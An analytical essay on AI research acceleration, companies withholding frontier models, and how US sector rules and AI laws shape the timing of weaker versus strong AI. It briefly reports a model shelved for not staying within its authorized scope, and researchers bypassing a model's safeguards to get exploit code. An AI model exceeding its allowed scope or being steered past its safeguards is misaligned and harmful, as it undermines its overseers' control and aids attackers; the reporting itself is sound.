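Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that crossing it requires the company to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the gain. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated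 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97.

In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So there is good evidence of a nearly twofold speed-up, but nobody has shown a lasting doubling.

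It is also unclear whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. As in Davidson's model, each improvement would come sooner than the last only if AI's help grew faster than the remaining problems got harder. One year of data is too little to distinguish this acceleration from a one-time gain that levels off once researchers who hardly used agents are using them all day.

The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose from $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises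 METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that development could by default speed up further.

### Models held back in 2026

In 2026, AI companies usually used new models internally for months before releasing them to the public. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March, and outside the company only selected organizations got it. The public first got a model of that line, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, at least ten weeks after Anthropic's researchers had access to one. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for using Anthropic's models in defensive cybersecurity.

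Three days later, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, and that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

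Anthropic reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order removed a useful product while the ability that had caused the alarm was still available in other models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and doubts that the order was neutral regulation. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

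OpenAI restricted its staff's use of GPT-6 Astra before it restricted customers' use. On August 7, after early evidence that the model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules, the company confined it to more secure research environments. The computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. By OpenAI's figures, total computing use in the work it analysed fell by only about 2%. The restriction therefore mostly shifted research to other models, at least for that week.

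OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public on September 3, less than four weeks after those restrictions. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full functions to a small group of testers. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version due in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Hong tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year, so the public did not wait long for a successor.

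| Model | Use inside the company or by selected users | General access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff by March; selected organizations | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners from June 9; suspended June 12; some US organizations again from June 26 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | | June 9; suspended June 12; restored July 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Under tighter internal controls from August 7; full cyber functions for selected testers | From September 3, without the full cyber functions |
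| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests by September | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Finished training in July | Still unreleased in early November |

The last row comes from METR's assessment, which used code names for three unreleased models. Two others finished training between August and October. Anthropic released other models in these months, including Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, so customers were getting new models while the company was already using better ones internally.

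### Why companies sell their best models

A company that kept its best models to itself would lose the money that pays for the next ones. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of eight times in the part of 2026 he covers. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, revenue rises by nearly 80% every three months, so a company that delays its best product by one quarter can buy much less computing power later, and customers may move to a rival in the meantime.

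Investors could still fund a long delay if they believed the withheld model would soon produce something much more valuable. A company therefore has the least reason to sell access to its model when strong AI seems close. Chips are also scarce, and a company may earn more in the long run by using them for its own research than by serving customers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long companies can keep a capability from the public by withholding a model. Epoch AI has estimated that open models catch up with the best closed ones within months. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024, on chess-style ratings based on people's votes between two answers. A 3.3% lead is about 50 rating points, which means people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57%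 of the time. The gap may be wider in research or cyberattacks, which are harder tests than chat.

If an open model matches a withheld one six months later, the developer has delayed public access to that level of ability by at most six months. The developer can stay ahead for longer, because by then it may be using a better model.

### Whether holding back buys time

Suppose strong AI is four years away at the pace of 2025. If internal use of AI doubles that pace, strong AI arrives in two years. If its developer then keeps it inside the company for six months, the public has only weaker AI for two and a half years, although the early period lasts just two. The delay gives hospitals and banks six more months with the tools they already have, but they can't use that time to learn from the system they will soon face.

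Faster progress also widens the gap between internal and public models for the same release delay. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, then after a three-month delay, the best internal model can do tasks 1.7 times as long as those the newly released model can do. If the length doubles every two months, the ratio is 2.8.

There is already some sign of a gap between released and unreleased models. Epoch AI finds that the best released models have improved by a steady 14 points a year on its capability index since September 2024, while METR found a marked acceleration inside Anthropic. Wildeford concludes that the acceleration is visible only to people who count the unreleased models. That seems too strong, because Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times before METR added newer unreleased models and got 1.9. Epoch AI's measure also tracks the best models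 from any company, while METR's tracks a single company, and a company that is catching up with its rivals improves faster than the field's best model.

Outsiders are clearly working from old information. Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report therefore did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using by March. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. McCandlish defends the secrecy about what is driving the speed-up by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible and will become stronger as the research speeds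 up.

A delay before strong AI spreads is more useful if somebody uses it. Glasswing's partners can find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have a model as good as Mythos 5. Open-weight models lag by some months, so the partners have about that long. The developer can also use the time to make the model safer, though Anthropic put only about 6% of its AI research computing into safety work in a sample week in July, a figure the company considers conservative, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Outside evaluators can keep the public better informed if they have real access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its own employees'. A hospital with no such access gets only the extra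 months, and it will probably spend them learning to use a model that the developer has already replaced.

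## How US rules in regulated industries delay AI

A hospital that wants AI to read its scans may need a regulator's permission as well as time and money, while the company that built the model can use it for research immediately, without anyone's permission.

Yudkowsky thinks this difference will stop weaker AI from changing the economy much before strong AI arrives. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he argued that housing, medicine and transport are limited by a lack of permission, not a lack of cleverness. Suppose a company needs one day to design a vaccine and five years to test it and get approval. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would shorten the whole process by less than a day. An AI that could build houses cheaply would be of little use in a city that does not allow new houses.

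His best-known example is a car that really drives itself. He suggests that the company whose AI ends the world could have built one with the same technology, but that regulators would not have approved it until a few years after the world ended.

He adds that small improvements earn nothing if the rules forbid them. A slightly better version of e-gold, a digital currency that American prosecutors shut down, would have been illegal too. Bitcoin succeeded because no government could easily stop it. If AI follows the same pattern, it could earn little in regulated industries for years while its abilities grow steadily, then have a huge effect once it can get around the rules.

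The economist Eli Dourado made a similar case in *Heretical thoughts on AI* in 2023, with examples from four of the largest American industries. In housing, the main cost in big cities comes from local limits on land use. In energy, new solar farms and transmission lines typically face years of delay and lawsuits. In transport, the law had banned supersonic flight over the United States for fifty years, and the government opposed removing even one person from freight train crews. In health, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient.

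Dourado points out that computers and the internet changed how people work but did little for productivity, because they did not remove these obstacles. He expects AI to transform the media, where nobody needs a permit, but the media make up only about 2% of world output.

His argument is weakest where smarter AI can help within the existing rules. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI picked candidates well enough that only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

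### What Christiano and others reply

Christiano answered by listing products that companies can improve without much interference, including factories, robots, semiconductors, solar panels, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre.

Even a small industry can contribute a lot to economic growth if it grows fast enough. Suppose an industry makes up 1% of output and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. It adds 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year. After ten years it makes up a tenth of the economy and adds three points a year, more than the rest of the economy does.

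However, some of the items on Christiano's list are easier to make than to use. A company can sell cheaper solar panels and power lines as soon as it can manufacture them, but its customers still need permission to install them.

Christiano also thought it unlikely that every government would block the same things. Yudkowsky replied that governments are remarkably consistent in making the same mistakes, and gave the example that no rich country has open borders.

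Governments may also relax rules that become expensive enough. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu discuss a similar question about tasks that AI cannot do, which hold up production in much the same way as a licence that nobody will grant. Besiroglu expects these tasks to become relatively more expensive as AI makes everything else cheaper, so investors will try hardest to automate them. Clancy answers that people have always had this incentive, yet American growth has stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century.

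Large potential gains can weaken a rule, but this may take decades if the people who would benefit are scattered or the people who would lose are well organised. American regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery because the harm from waiting was obvious. But most expensive cities have not allowed many more homes despite high house prices, since existing owners benefit from the shortage. No president ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight until 2025.

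### Driverless cars

In the United States, the federal government regulates how cars are built, and the states regulate who or what may drive them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for parts such as brakes and mirrors, and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. New Atlas' *Purpose-built robotaxis get official nod for paid operation in the US* explains that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, avoided a federal obstacle by adapting ordinary cars that still have steering wheels and pedals.

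Amazon's driverless-taxi company, Zoox, could not do this because its vehicle has neither. It needed exemptions from eight federal standards, including those for windshield wipers and defrosters, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco for about a year when NHTSA granted the exemptions in July 2026, for two years and up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Rules written for human drivers have delayed its business, and it still needs state permits before it can charge passengers.

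The effect of rules on Waymo is harder to measure. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel, then to test them without one, and then to deploy them. It also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), first to carry passengers for free and later to charge them. Decisions cited by the CPUC (2026) show that the state had no procedure for letting companies charge passengers until late 2020.

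Arizona's rules were much lighter. The state allowed Waymo to charge for rides from early 2018, but the company did not open a driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). So even with permission, Waymo, which had worked on the technology since 2009, needed more than two years to get the service ready.

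In October 2018 Waymo received California's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel (Hawkins 2018, *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California*). It could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, almost three years after the Phoenix launch. The rules caused part of that gap, but San Francisco's steep, crowded streets are also harder to drive on than Phoenix's suburbs. Paid driverless rides in San Francisco began about fourteen years after the project started, and state rules probably account for no more than three of those years.

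Once Waymo could charge for rides, it grew quickly. Oh (2026) reports that its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. Since then, growth seems to have slowed. According to FutureSearch (2026), a site that publishes machine-written forecasts, a spokesperson said in November that Waymo was providing "over half a million" trips a week. The site puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles, based on recall filings, and counts 15 cities, though others count as few as 13. The cars' weekly mileage rose by about half between the spring and late November, so rides have probably grown more than the company has announced. Waymo seems very unlikely to reach the million rides a week it had hoped for by the end of 2026.

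By comparison, Americans own nearly 300 million cars and trucks, or more than 60,000 for each Waymo. The federal limit of 2,500 vehicles does not apply to Waymo's cars, so the fleet is still small largely because of money and technology. In February, Waymo announced a $16 billion investment round, 45 times its annualized revenue that month, which Sacra (2026) estimates at $355 million.

Freeways were mainly a technical problem. Waymo had been carrying the public around Phoenix for five years before it first took passengers on freeways without a driver, in both Phoenix and California, in November 2025. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had been driving into construction zones, and it recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Freeway rides resumed in July. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass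 police who were slowing traffic.

The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The company then suspended freeway rides everywhere, including in three states where no regulator had ordered it to, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The ban followed a problem that Waymo had already tried and failed to fix. It will probably hurt the company's business most at airports, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman points out in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

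In some places, rules and politics are the main obstacle to driverless cars. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) reports that opposition from unions and local politicians has slowed their arrival in Boston and Washington, DC. Rogers's *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (2026) reports that a bill a Washington councilmember revised in November would limit each operator to 200 vehicles. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a city that keeps them out for years is delaying a technology that already works reasonably well.

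A lack of rules can also delay AI. In some cities, Waymo takes only months to go from mapping the streets to charging for rides. Its co-chief executive expects much slower progress where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026).

Regulators have begun to relax some of the rules. NHTSA plans to drop requirements that make sense only for human drivers. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 and stop states from banning automated driving. It passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February and was still waiting for the full committee in May. California has authorised driverless trucks. A federal agency has let driverless trucks that stop beside a highway use warning lights on the cab, instead of the warnings a driver would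 normally have to get out and place on the road. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, plans to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030.

Yudkowsky's example therefore looks too pessimistic about getting permission. Regulators in several states approved driverless taxis while the technology was visibly imperfect. Christiano thought the important question would be whether companies could add later improvements to cars already on the road. A taxi company can send new software to its whole fleet, so a much better AI driver could reach 4,488 Waymos quickly. Most other Americans would get it only as fast as companies could build suitable cars, and the average American car is more than twelve years old.

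### Medical AI

Most software that diagnoses or treats disease needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can use the *510(k)* route, often without a new clinical trial, if its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The *De Novo* route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. *Premarket approval* is for devices that could do the most harm, and it requires the strongest evidence.

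Nearly all AI medical devices have gone through the FDA's 510(k) clearance process. By mid-2025, the agency's public list contained more than 1,200 AI devices, about three quarters of them for radiology, so US regulation does not keep AI out of medicine altogether. But clearance only allows a company to sell a device, and somebody still has to pay for it and doctors have to use it.

IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker tested it on 900 patients, applied to the FDA in January 2018 and had authorisation by April. But doctors had to wait until 2021 for a billing code that covered this kind of test, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, did not set a national price until 2022.

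Use was still low after that. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched billions of American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found only about 15,000 for AI tests of this kind, although some 38 million Americans have diabetes and doctors advise most of them to have their eyes checked every year or two. The only other use of AI with more than 10,000 claims was assessing narrowed heart arteries, which had about 67,000. Claims miss some use, because a hospital can pay for AI from its own budget without billing anyone. Even so, these numbers are very low for a country with hundreds of cleared devices.

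The FDA's review delayed IDx-DR by about three months. Payment rules delayed it by nearly three years, though doctors could use the program meanwhile if they found another way to pay. The rest of the delay has more to do with cost and organisation, since a clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it, and arrange appointments for patients whose results are bad.

It is harder to say how much of the time before the application was due to rules. The FDA required evidence from patients, but a careful hospital would have wanted that evidence anyway. With new drugs, much of a trial's length comes from biology. A six-month trial can't show that a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years, whatever the law requires.

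FDA review is also poorly suited to software that improves every few months. After the agency authorises a device, a major change can require a new application. Since 2022 the law has allowed companies to get certain planned changes approved in advance, such as retraining a program on more scans. But replacing the whole model with a much more capable one may still require a new review.

Hospitals can use AI for much of their work without FDA permission. For example, software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient does not make a diagnosis, so hospitals can buy it like any other office product. In August 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, made such a tool available to doctors in 40 hospitals and more than 600 clinics. This helps explain why health care firms report using AI slightly more often than American firms in general, despite the rules they face.

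Lighter regulation also has drawbacks. Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis program without FDA clearance, and outside researchers later found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases at the hospital they studied. An FDA review might have delayed the program by a year, but might also have revealed the problem before hundreds of hospitals were using the program.

### Work that needs no approval

A programmer can install an AI agent and have it rewriting code within hours. No government agency has to inspect it first, and the programmer can usually undo its mistakes. This is probably one reason coding tools have earned so much so soon.

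Most office work is similar, although some of it requires a licensed person to take responsibility. A lawyer must sign a court filing, for example, and an accountant must sign an audit. These rules preserve a job for the person who signs, but that person can still let weaker AI do most of the drafting and checking.

Banks usually do not need approval to buy an AI system, but regulators expect them to be able to explain why they refused someone a loan. A bank may therefore use AI for customer service years before it lets AI decide who can borrow. Finance firms are nevertheless among the heavier users of AI, so regulation has not kept them from starting to use it.

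### How much of the economy these rules cover

Nobody publishes a figure for the share of American output that depends on prior approval. A rough estimate can start from official figures for each industry's recent share of the economy, rounded here to the nearest half a percentage point.

| Industry | Share of US output |
|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 8% |
| Finance and insurance | 7.5% |
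| Construction | 4.5% |
| Transport and warehousing | 3.5% |
| Utilities | 1.5% |
| **Total** | **25%** |

Real estate would add about 14 percentage points and bring the total to nearly two fifths. But most of that output is rent on existing buildings, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. AI could do little to increase that rent even if no city limited new building.

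Even 25% is too high an estimate of the work that rules keep from AI, because these industries also employ people to send bills, answer calls and order supplies. If half of the work in these industries needed approval, which is only a guess, the share would be about 12.5%. But the table leaves out drug manufacturing, schools and government, which have their own restrictions. A reasonable range is 10% to 40% of output, depending mostly on how one counts housing and the office work in regulated firms.

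Rules on this scale would slow growth without making very fast growth impossible. Christiano's test requires the economy to grow by 19% a year for four years. If a quarter of output did not grow at all, the rest would have to grow by 24% a year, or by 28% if two fifths did not grow.

These figures assume that more software can make up for less health care or housing. But people would want more health care and housing as they got richer, and the prices of both would rise. The regulated industries would then take up a larger share of spending and hold back growth more than their present size suggests. This is the best argument for Dourado's view, and it is strongest for housing.

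### What sector rules do to the order

Sector rules slow the spread of weaker AI in hospitals, on roads and in parts of banking, but they do almost nothing to slow AI research. An AI company does not need the FDA's permission to have a model design experiments or write training code. The rules therefore leave these industries less time to use weaker AI heavily before strong AI arrives, and possibly none.

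Energy is a partial exception, because delays there could postpone strong AI too. AI companies need a lot of electricity for their data centres, and new power plants and transmission lines face the delays Dourado describes, which could hold up the training of larger models. Companies can partly avoid these delays by building where power is available, whereas a hospital cannot move to a state with easier rules.

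The rules could also make the eventual adoption of AI more sudden. Besiroglu argues that when a bottleneck disappears, all the progress it was holding back can take effect at once. Suppose a state bans AI from prescribing medicine for ten years while the technology improves, and then lifts the ban. Its patients would go directly from human doctors to a very capable system, and doctors and regulators would not have had years to learn from a weaker one.

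The same rules would delay strong AI, as long as it and its operators obeyed them. Any cure it found would still have to go through clinical trials, but a system acting against its operators would not seek regulatory approval. Sector rules can therefore delay many of the benefits of strong AI while doing little to prevent the catastrophe that worries Yudkowsky.

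## How US laws on AI itself affect the order

Most of the rules that slow AI in hospitals and on roads are older than the AI they affect. Since 2024, American states have also passed laws about AI itself, and the federal government has tried to override many of them.

How US AI laws affect the order depends on what they regulate. Rules on using AI, such as a duty to tell job applicants that AI ranked them, mostly slow the spread of weaker AI, because they fall on the employers, banks and hospitals that adopt it. Rules on developing and releasing frontier models mostly slow strong AI, because they fall on the few companies that might build it. Limits on electricity and data centres slow both, because companies need computing power to train new models and to run the ones they already sell.

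The frontier models of 2026 still seem to be weaker AI, so a rule that delays their release also delays customers' access to the best weaker AI. Such a rule barely delays strong AI if the developer can keep using the model internally.

The table shows the legal position as of December 2026. A measure shortens the early period if it reduces the time between the wide use of weaker AI and the arrival of strong AI.

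| Measure | Date | Status | Target | Likely effect on the early period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Replaced before it took effect | Use in hiring, lending, health care and similar decisions | Would have shortened it |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | May 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | The same uses, mainly through notices | Shortens it slightly |
| Connecticut SB 5 | May 2026 | Signed | Use in employment and consumer systems | Shortens it slightly |
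| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force | Frontier developers | Lengthens it slightly |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | Lengthens it slightly |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Passed | Frontier developers | Lengthens it slightly |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | In force | State AI laws | Depends on which laws fall |
| White House legislative framework | March 2026 | Recommendation to Congress | State AI laws | Depends on what Congress passes |
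| Order on frontier model security | June 2026 | In force, but voluntary for companies | Release of frontier models | Almost none |
| FTC policy statement | July 2026 | Proposed | State laws on use | Would lengthen it |
| Executive Order 14434 | September 2026 | In force | The government's own wording | None for now |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Frontier developers | Almost none |
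| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | In the House, under revision | Frontier developers | Would probably lengthen it |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | September 2026 | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate | Data centres | Small and unclear |

### Colorado's two laws on use

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was one of the first broad state laws on AI. It required companies that build or use "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care, and it required yearly impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and on April 27 a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May the legislature voted to replace it, 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House.

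The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about a person's access to education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential government services. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants must tell them, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the AI played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a review by a person with the authority to change the decision. The employer must provide that review as far as is commercially reasonable.

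Reviewing rejected applications on request should cost most employers fairly little. Suppose a company gets 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, 2% of the rejected applicants ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take about 100 hours, while spending five minutes reading each application would take more than 800.

The law exempts many common uses of AI, including tools that only summarise, translate or draft material for a person to review. It also exempts most chatbots if their terms forbid using them for these decisions. An employer can have AI summarise applications without telling anyone, but must give notice if AI ranks them. The law therefore adds costs to deep uses of AI, such as ranking, but not to shallow ones, such as summarising.

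Colorado's new AI law also hardly affects AI research, because a company that builds a system only for research or its own internal purposes does not count as a developer. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law's start.

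### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed its own law on frontier model safety, SB 315, in 2026.

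Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, so these laws should slow strong AI very little. A company with $5 billion in revenue that had 20 people working full time on compliance, at $500,000 each, would spend 0.2% of its revenue on them. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have gone further in some ways by having state-approved private bodies certify AI models and giving developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits.

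The White House stopped a similar bill in Utah without overriding any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary.

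### Federal action without a new statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify such laws. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes that review as still stalled in May 2026.

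An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Congress can override state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a four-page framework that itself imposes no duties.

In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a proposed statement about state AI laws. Under the statement, federal law would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. If courts sided with the FTC, firms could use weaker AI for hiring and lending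 with fewer restrictions.

The administration has also considered reviewing frontier models before their release. In May 2026, after previews of Claude Mythos raised fears about cyberattacks, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs. Trump called off a ceremony to sign a milder order on May 21, then signed a similar one on June 2. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the signed order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance. Developers can instead voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before other partners get it.

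If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, as METR estimates, then by the end of the 30-day wait the developer might have an internal model that can do tasks about a fifth longer than the one under review. A compulsory review would therefore delay the public's access to each new model by a month. It would delay strong AI only slightly, through lost revenue, unless it also covered internal use.

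The administration signed an order that ruled out mandatory clearance, and ten days later it used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. So the government can already block a release under older laws.

Other federal measures rely on cooperation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with developers. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls and audits. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

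The accord could still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Executive Order 14434, which renamed AI in government documents the same day, put no duties on companies, but it started work on a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, existing AI laws could cover more or fewer products.

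### The FRONTIER Act

The most important bill began as a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while letting them keep regulating how people use it. Obernolte and Trahan then split it into separate bills and introduced the part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23.

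The July bill would place more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. Those with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to write a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to let a licensed outside organisation examine their safety work at any time.

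Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a single violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million, which is about 7% of revenue for a company just above the $5 billion revenue threshold but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that the model will help cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on new evidence. Together they come to 135 days, a little longer than the length of tasks AI can do takes to double. Unlike the voluntary review, an order could delay strong AI itself, because it covers internal use. But the Secretary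 would have to notice the danger in time, and the company could lose its lead to foreign rivals that the order did not cover.

The July version would also bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version also requires disclosure and audits when AI helps to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

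### Electricity and data centres

Federal bills on data centres are mostly about who pays for them. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it. Another bill would require data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

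Neither bill would slow AI much. If a data centre costs $40 billion to build and fill with chips, and needs $1 billion of grid upgrades, making the owner pay for the upgrades would add 2.5% to the cost. Refusing to connect the data centre to the grid would matter far more.

A real shortage of power would slow both weaker and strong AI, but perhaps not equally. A company with too few chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. If it puts customers first, strong AI comes later. If it thinks strong AI is close, it may put research first, so customers would wait longer for useful products while strong AI arrived nearly on schedule.

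### Why the scope of preemption matters

Suppose that, under present laws, most hospitals and banks will use weaker AI for much of their work by 2030 and strong AI will arrive in 2032. Deep use of weaker AI would then precede strong AI by two years. If Congress overrode state rules on using AI and this brought deep use forward to 2029, the gap would be three years. If Congress instead overrode state rules on developing AI without replacing them, and this brought strong AI forward to 2031, the gap would be one year.

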